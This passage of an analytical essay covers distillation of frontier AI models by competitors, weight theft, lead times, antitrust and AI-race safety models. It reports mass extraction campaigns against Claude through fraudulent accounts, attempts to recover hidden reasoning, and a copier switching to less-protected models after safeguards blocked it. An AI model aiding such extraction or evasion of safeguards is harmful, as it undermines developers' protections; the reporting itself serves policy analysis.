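Through distillation, a follower can copy some of a model's ability without knowing how the leader produced it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The follower collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to give those answers a high probability. For each token, the training penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 4.6 if *q* is 0.01 and about 0.7 if *q* is 0.5. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the total penalty over millions or billions of tokens, until the student writes much as the teacher would.

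In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned, which carry more information than the single token it wrote. Companies rarely show customers those probabilities, so a competitor usually has only the text. Epoch considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this cruder version. Text that includes the teacher's reasoning teaches the student much more than a bare answer. The answer to a sum may be one token long, but a worked solution gives the student hundreds of tokens to imitate and shows the steps in order. Developers therefore try to hide their models' full reasoning, and copiers try to recover it.

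How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. After DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8. A student with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Epoch tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation does not need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But to reason well on many kinds of task, a model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error.

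Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed published account of distillation by competitors. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

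By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days, assuming for Alibaba and Moonshot that the activity lasted all three months.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
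| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells what the others are accused of copying. The counts also depend heavily on the period covered. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, which Lawfare describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Not every exchange is training data, either. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

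Other American sources support the basic accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms, calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and says that it significantly shortens their development time. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign, which it linked to people associated with Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, it involved 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from over 4,000 users, and OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Large-scale copying probably took place, but it is much less clear how far behind these companies would be without it.

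### Open weights and stolen weights

An open-weight release gives rivals a working model the same day, without a training run of their own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Anyone who downloads an open model catches up with its publisher, but remains as far behind the best closed models as the publisher is. A developer can withhold the weights of its next model, but it cannot take back weights it has already released.

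Companies keep changing their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. Epoch sees signs that Alibaba is also moving towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, abandoned its closed-model policy after DeepSeek's success with R1.

Theft would give a rival the leader's best model at once. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer in about a day. In March 2023, about a week after Meta had offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Stolen methods are slower to use, because the thief must still train a model, but they stay useful for longer. In 2024 American prosecutors charged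 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Better security is the remedy, but it slows the leader's own researchers, who work faster when they can see each other's results.

### How long leads have lasted

Leads among the top AI models have been short. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. Many of those changes came from score differences too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the lead the next month with 153.7, but the range of uncertainty around each score is about ten points wide. The scores show that a few companies have stayed close together, but they are weak evidence of which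 one was ahead in a given month. Epoch AI finds that the United States has produced every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The best-known estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models is four months, but it depends on a lenient test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. The average gap is four months under this test and six months if the open model's main score has to be higher.

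Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed at least five months earlier. Under the lenient test, however, Kimi may count as level with Gemini because the uncertainty is so large. Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So a lag of four months is probably near the bottom of the plausible range. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023.

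A different index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, gives a similar result. Using its scores, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

On cyber tasks, which bear more directly on power over rivals, the gaps are mostly longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model it had tested on such tasks at the time, and estimated that it was four to seven months behind the frontier. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was then seven months old. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch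 used its own index of cyber ability and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch's estimate does not show that the gap has grown again.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 but still performed significantly below the newest frontier models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Part of the test measured how far a model could get towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. There is some truth in this, since a model trained on another model's answers can only imitate the answers it gets. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cyber answers from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to models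 it judged less protected. But withheld answers cannot be the whole explanation, because open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a subject on which no developer withholds answers.

### What the scores miss

Once all models do well on a benchmark, it stops separating them, and followers look closer to the leaders than they are. R1 and its 7-billion-parameter student look almost equal on MATH, an older set of mathematics problems, where they scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, but on AIME they scored 79.8 and 55.5. An index that combines many benchmarks reduces this problem if somebody keeps adding harder ones. Public scores also make open models look closer than they are. Epoch warns that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising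 the public scores.

Public scores also cover only the models that outsiders can test. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the speaker on ChinaTalk, and OpenAI released it the following March. During those seven months, no public measure could have shown how far ahead OpenAI was. The real lead equals the public lead plus the leader's release delay, minus the follower's. If the leader waits seven months to release a model and the follower waits one, a public lead of four months is a real lead of ten. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays, and a leader that uses a model only for its own research need never release it.

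Even with a perfect measure, the size of a lead would depend on which rival the leader is compared with. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and the gap for OpenAI was wider. A company can be seven weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, seven months ahead of China, and out of reach for a country that has no frontier developer. Rapid changes in which company leads are therefore a check on that company only as long as the other two or three leading companies stay independent and keep up.

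All these lags are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the frontier was where the follower is today from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The second is a forecast and may be much longer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

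A rival that stays six months behind a moving leader is advancing as fast as the leader, so at that pace it would catch up six months after the leader stopped. If catching up would take a year instead, the rival must slow to half its pace once the leader stops. This makes sense if much of the rival's speed comes from copying the leader's answers and seeing what the leader has shown to be possible, because a leader that has stopped provides nothing new of either kind. If so, a leader could pause for longer than its measured lead without losing it. However, the one-year estimate rests on the forecasters' judgement, and a rival with enough compute and good researchers might not slow down so much.

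Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. If he is right, a follower whose lag stays at six months is falling further behind in capability, because each month now brings more progress.

### Restricted releases

In the past, followers kept up partly because leaders published their methods and sold their best models to anyone. Access to the best models began to narrow in 2026. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public, and says it has seen no attempts to distil either. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and users whose accounts look suspicious may have to prove their identity. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* quotes Anthropic's estimate that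 its new safeguards have cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent.

The same article cites an unverified report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they found weaker. If that is true, the least protected of the leading models determines how fast followers can copy, and one company's precautions achieve little. Each leader also has a commercial reason to keep selling its best model, since customers it turns away can go to a competitor. Competition among the leaders therefore helps keep distillation possible for everyone behind them.

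It is too early to see the effect of these restrictions in the measured lags. AISI's figure of four to seven months came from comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both on general sale. A better test will be how soon an open model matches Mythos Preview, which is restricted. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, expects the usual cycle to continue. It says one developer jumped ahead at the start of each era of language models, and the others then worked out what it had done and closed the gap, because "nothing stays secret forever".

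Rivals saw each of those earlier jumps when the leader put its model on sale. If a leader kept its best model for its own researchers, rivals could learn from it only through staff moves, theft and guesswork. Epoch expects the use of such models in research to matter much more within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

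## Market concentration and the rules against shutting rivals out

Developers can keep one another in check only while several of them can afford to stay near the frontier. Rising costs could drive most of them out even if everyone competed fairly. Antitrust law does nothing about these costs, but it forbids some of the ways a strong company can shut rivals out.

### Why AI favours a few large companies

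Training a model costs the same however many customers it serves, and answering each request costs comparatively little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year to run for each customer. A company with 100 million customers breaks even at $30 per customer, but a company with 10 million needs $120. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic example of economies of scale. They add that the same model can check code, plan holidays and edit text, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries.

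Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. The number of developers a market can support is roughly the industry's surplus after running costs, divided by what one developer must spend to stay at the frontier. If the surplus is $30 billion and staying at the frontier costs $10 billion, the market can support three developers. If the cost then triples while the surplus only doubles, it can support two. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will grow faster.

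Generative AI revenue has grown. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By August 2026 a single coding tool, Cursor, was earning at a rate of about $4 billion a year, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. The comparison is rough because the Cursor figure comes from a newsletter and extrapolates from recent sales, and because Cursor passes some of the money on to the developers whose models it uses.

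Figures for capital spending are more reliable, because listed companies must publish them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion in 2025, and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Some of that money pays for things other than AI. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can draw on profits from their older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from outside investors, much of it from those companies.

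Customers also supply data that can improve the next model, which then attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper of January 2026, represents this loop by the ratio η/μ, where η is how strongly use improves the model and μ is how fast the data loses its value. The paper predicts that above a certain ratio the market becomes a natural monopoly, even if no firm behaves unfairly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. The paper argues that training on human feedback and on machine-generated data is pushing the industry over that threshold.

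Korinek and Vipra give reasons to doubt this. They don't consider user data the main source of improvement, and they cite work by Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from extra data if the returns to data fall quickly enough. Unlike a social network, a chatbot also doesn't become much more useful to one person because others use it. Korinek and Vipra worry more about research feedback, which could eventually let one developer dominate the market.

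Compute suppliers are more concentrated than AI developers. According to the OECD, three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of 98 per cent for GPUs in data centres. None of these figures counts the chips Google designs for itself. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, partly because firms may have won more customers by being efficient. Still, a developer that cannot get chips from Nvidia has few other suppliers.

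### What has kept the market open

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their paper because the market changed so fast. Their first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI as having a significant technical lead with GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. The top models were so similar that users preferred the first to the fourth only about 58 per cent of the time. Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which shows that a newcomer could still enter if it had enough money.

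The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent. It also found that the number of developers at what it calls the economic frontier had risen from two to eight in three years. A model is on that frontier if no better one is available at the same price. A cheap, fairly weak model can therefore qualify, so the eight developers' models were not necessarily equally capable. Bills may not fall with prices, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

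Customers can often switch between AI developers easily, because a program that sends requests to one company's model can usually send them to another's after small changes, and many services offer models from several developers side by side. Switching gets harder once a customer has built an AI system into its procedures, security and records. Open-weight models limit what any seller can charge, but only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones.

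Competition this fierce may not last. Korinek and Vipra note that developers' prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running the models, leaving little to pay for training. Many online platforms lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, and the hope of such profits had attracted so many entrants in the first place. Some smaller AI developers have already given up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

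### Who owns whom

Many companies that compete in AI also own parts of one another. Microsoft disclosed in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Locks In OpenAI Partnership Through 2032*. The percentage is reliable for that date, but the value changes whenever OpenAI raises money. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, reportedly without voting rights. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, booked about $28.7 billion in gains related to AI. These are second-hand figures for paper gains, and Alphabet's may include other holdings.

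Such stakes weaken the incentive to compete. If Microsoft's own models took a customer worth $100 in profit from OpenAI, Microsoft would gain the $100 and lose about $27 through its stake. It would still want the customer, but less than a company with no stake would. But these investments have also kept independent developers competitive. Without Amazon's and Google's money, Anthropic might not have been able to challenge OpenAI, or Google itself.

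A developer can also ask its investors not to fund its rivals. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI insisted on this in October 2024 with the investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia. Nvidia has since also backed Anthropic.

### What the rules forbid

Antitrust law allows a company to be large or far ahead of its rivals. American courts distinguish between a monopoly gained or kept by excluding rivals and one that grew out of "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". European and British law also permit dominance but forbid its abuse. The table gives the main rules in simplified form.

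| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mergers** | Unlawful if they may substantially lessen competition. Parties to large deals must notify and wait. An agency that objects goes to court. | Unlawful if they would significantly impede effective competition. Large deals need the European Commission's approval first. | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a deal that substantially lessens competition. Notification is mostly voluntary. |
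| **Shutting rivals out** | A firm with monopoly power may not gain or keep it by exclusionary conduct. | A dominant firm may not abuse its position. | Much the same as in the EU. |
| **Refusing to supply** | Seldom unlawful. | Unlawful for a dominant firm in narrow conditions, usually when rivals cannot do without the product. | Much the same as in the EU. |

An exclusive dealing contract stops a customer or supplier from dealing with the other side's competitors. Most are harmless, but they become unlawful when they close off so much of the market that rivals cannot reach enough customers or buy enough supplies. Authorities are strictest with companies that are already dominant. Related rules cover tying, in which a company makes customers take a second product to get one they need.

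The EU and the UK have also passed laws that impose duties on the largest digital companies whether or not they have abused their power. Korinek and Vipra suggest that developers whose models become platforms could fall under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and would then have to give other businesses access on equal terms.

### The cloud partnerships

Merger rules are written for deals in which one company takes control of another, but the largest investments in AI developers did not give the investors control. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the country's two antitrust agencies, ordered five companies to explain their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what they disclosed. The publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic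 and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic.

The agreements required the developers to spend much of this money on the investor's cloud services, an arrangement the FTC's staff called "circular spending". In return, the developers got discounted compute. The cloud companies got shares, a cut of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights and a say in the developers' decisions. They also got technical and business information that other companies could not see, which they might use to build competing models. The staff warned that a cloud company might deny compute to developers other than its partner, and that the agreements could make it harder for a developer to move to another cloud.

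The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, partly dissented from the report and became the agency's chairman a few days later. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance as uncertain under the new administration. By March 2025, the British CMA had examined the same three partnerships and concluded that none qualified for investigation as a merger. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it.

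The partners later loosened some of the terms themselves. In an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI was allowed to develop some products with other companies. But OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by the FTC's count. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach artificial general intelligence, the stage at which a model can do any mental work people can. OpenAI would therefore have to share a sudden breakthrough with Microsoft. That limits what OpenAI could do alone, but does little to protect anyone else from the two companies together.

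### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The site holds more than three million models, and 18 million developers use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The deal is a vertical merger, one between companies at different stages of the same supply chain. Such a merger may let the buyer deny rivals something they need, even though it removes no direct competitor.

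Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support models from every developer and chips from every maker. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. The rival chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm have particular reason to worry, because they invested in Hugging Face while it was independent and use the site to test and promote their hardware.

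The US Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". This account comes from two unnamed people quoted in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. The department routinely questions other companies about proposed mergers and has not said whether it will challenge this one. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

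The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. When chips are scarce, a promise of extra supply can be worth more to a developer than a discount. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts the Groq deal at $20 billion.

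The investigation into chip supply probably matters more than the merger for the balance between AI developers. Other sites can host a model's weights, and Nvidia has little reason to help one developer dominate the rest, because it sells more chips when many developers have models to run. But if Nvidia used Hugging Face to keep other chipmakers weak, developers would keep depending on a single supplier that can decide who gets compute first.

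### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor offers programmers a choice of models from several developers, so it depends on companies that may also compete with it. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it did not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms. AI Central reports that he acknowledged using OpenAI's models to generate training data and called this standard practice in the industry.

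OpenAI was thus refusing to supply a competitor it had done business with for nearly four years. American courts have occasionally punished a monopolist for ending a profitable relationship to harm a rival. But OpenAI is not the only seller of frontier models, and fear of copying is a plausible business reason for ending supply. A complaint in Europe would probably have failed as well, because Cursor could manage without OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. Users could also have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude.

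The cut-off never took effect. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the two companies reached a new agreement in December, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. No authority had ordered OpenAI to reverse its decision. Cursor had alternatives, and OpenAI presumably wanted the business.

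Rivalry among suppliers would protect customers less if all the suppliers refused the same ones. Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering buying Windsurf, and ended OpenAI's access two months later. If one developer's model became much better than the rest, a refusal could cripple a competitor, and the law on refusal to supply would become more useful. The OECD warns of a similar danger when developers give only selected companies access to their most capable models, because those companies may be large incumbents.

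### Five years in court

Even when a company has broken the rules, the remedy can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. He announced the remedies in September 2025, and Google appealed.

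The case had taken 58 months by then. In that time, first place on Epoch AI's index would change hands about 36 times if each leader held it for the recent median of seven weeks. The case had also lasted about eight times as long as the average seven-month lag between American and Chinese models. If a developer gained a decisive advantage by unlawful means, a case begun the same day would almost certainly end too late to help.

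Slow remedies can still help with advantages that last for years, such as control of chips, cloud computing and the channels through which people reach AI. Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and extended the ban to its Gemini chatbot, which did not exist when the case began. A default position on billions of phones would have been valuable regardless of which company had the best model at the time. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

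A remedy can also spread technology long after the misconduct began. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes a 1956 settlement, reached seven years after the government sued, that made the telephone monopoly AT&T license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Economists later found that the settlement increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15 per cent, and historians credit it with helping to create the American semiconductor industry. The transistor was still worth copying in 1956, but seven-year-old AI methods would be of little use to a company trying to catch up. A similar order could still be very useful if it covered current methods and the models themselves.

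Authorities can act faster when they intervene before the harm occurs. If a merger needs approval, the target stays independent while officials decide. Authorities can also issue temporary orders. In December 2025, the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that excluded rival AI chatbots. The prospect of an investigation may deter companies from attempting a merger, though they may instead license the target's technology and hire its staff because that looks less like a merger.

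Speed also depends on whether a government wants to act, and one that thinks it is racing another country has a reason to spare its own leading company. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and authorities in the United States, Britain, the EU, South Korea and China have looked into its conduct. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, concluded that these efforts had largely stalled and were at further risk because governments wanted to get ahead in AI. Asked about the Hugging Face inquiry, a Justice Department spokesperson declined to comment but said the department would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence".

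Even if the courts worked quickly, a larger gap in antitrust law would remain. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research may pull ahead without buying a competitor, signing an exclusive contract or refusing to supply anyone, and such a lead is lawful. Korinek and Vipra suggest making leading developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would probably take new legislation, because ordinary antitrust law would rarely require it. They acknowledge that such sharing raises safety problems. The leading developers are instead asking for stronger protection against copying.

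### The law on copying

A developer's first protection is its contract with its customers. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and OpenAI says its terms are similar to xAI's. A developer can close the account of anyone who breaks such a term and sue for damages. These remedies do little against a company abroad that has opened thousands of accounts under false names. A contract also generally binds only those who agreed to it, so someone who gets a model's collected answers from a third party may not have breached any contract.

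Copyright adds little. American law protects only works with a human author, so most of what a model writes by itself is unprotected. The developers are also in an awkward position when they complain of copying, since they trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. The *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles this way.

Trade secret law offers stronger protection, but it covers less than developers might like. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished training methods and the weights of a closed model should qualify. The law forbids acquiring them by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, but it allows anyone to discover a secret independently or work it out from a product obtained honestly. A follower that studies a model's answers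 that it has paid for can therefore argue that it is only examining a product. The developer has a better case if the follower used false identities or tricked the model into revealing reasoning that the developer had hidden.

Criminal law can punish individuals who steal secrets, but a conviction does not retrieve files that have already reached a competitor. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, in January 2026, almost two years after prosecutors charged him.

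Governments could also act directly against the companies doing the copying. The United States can put a foreign company on a trade blacklist that cuts it off from American technology, or impose sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, and lawmakers could require the same of companies that sell access to models. Identity checks would make mass copying more expensive, but a copier could still get access through intermediaries or copy models from a developer in another country.

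If these measures worked, they would also lengthen the leader's lead. Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps pace partly by copying the leader's answers. If losing access to those answers slowed the follower to 80 per cent of the leader's pace, it would be 8.4 months behind after a year and 10.8 after two.

The effect of these measures depends on whom they restrain. A ban on distillation that held back only Chinese developers would help all the American ones and might leave the gaps between them unchanged. The same ban applied to xAI would protect OpenAI from an American competitor. If one developer became dominant, its terms of service could also shut rivals out, because many of the companies best placed to challenge it would be customers that had agreed not to compete with it.

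Letting everyone copy freely would keep developers closer together, but a company that expects rivals to take its results within weeks has less reason to pay for research and more reason to hide its findings and its best models. Corrigan describes research suggesting that competition increases innovation up to a point, then discourages it by reducing the reward. Stealing a model's weights is more dangerous than imitating the model, because the thief can remove its safeguards. A government could therefore punish theft severely while tolerating some learning from published answers, which would leave the leader's rivals one of their main ways of catching up.

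## What racing does to safety

The prisoner's dilemma explains why developers who stay level may all race, but not how much danger racing adds. Researchers have built several formal models to work that out.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent and money and is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. If the winner chose 0.25, everyone faces a 75 per cent risk, however careful the losers were.

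Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, and that level is also its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), Δ/*e* equals the leader's lead, Δ.

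Extra teams tend to narrow that lead. If μ is 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), and the average risk of disaster at full enmity is as follows.

| Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is higher when teams know more about their own and each other's strength. A team that cannot tell where it stands gains only a small and uncertain advantage by cutting safety, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind also knows that caution will lose it the race. At full enmity, the average risk is the same whether teams know only their own strength or everyone's, so the whole increase comes from teams learning their own.

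These percentages depend heavily on the values chosen for μ and *e*. If μ is 4, skill counts for much more than risk-taking, and the average risk with three fully informed teams falls from 75 to about 32 per cent. *Racing to the precipice* therefore concludes only that extra teams "can" increase the danger. They can also reduce it slightly. If *e* is 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39 to 37.5 per cent, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more care.

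Racing also lowers the teams' own payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's average payoff in this game. With three informed teams at full enmity and μ at 1, each team has a one-in-three chance of winning and the winner's average safety is 0.25, so each team's payoff averages 0.083. If all three were perfectly safe, it would average 0.333. Promising in advance to share the winnings would help by lowering enmity (*e*).

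All the teams in this model agree about how dangerous a given shortcut is, but real developers do not. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers trying to act responsibly may disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably nowhere near the frontier, so the number relevant to this risk is much smaller.

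### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which developers choose their speed instead of their safety. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent of compute goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

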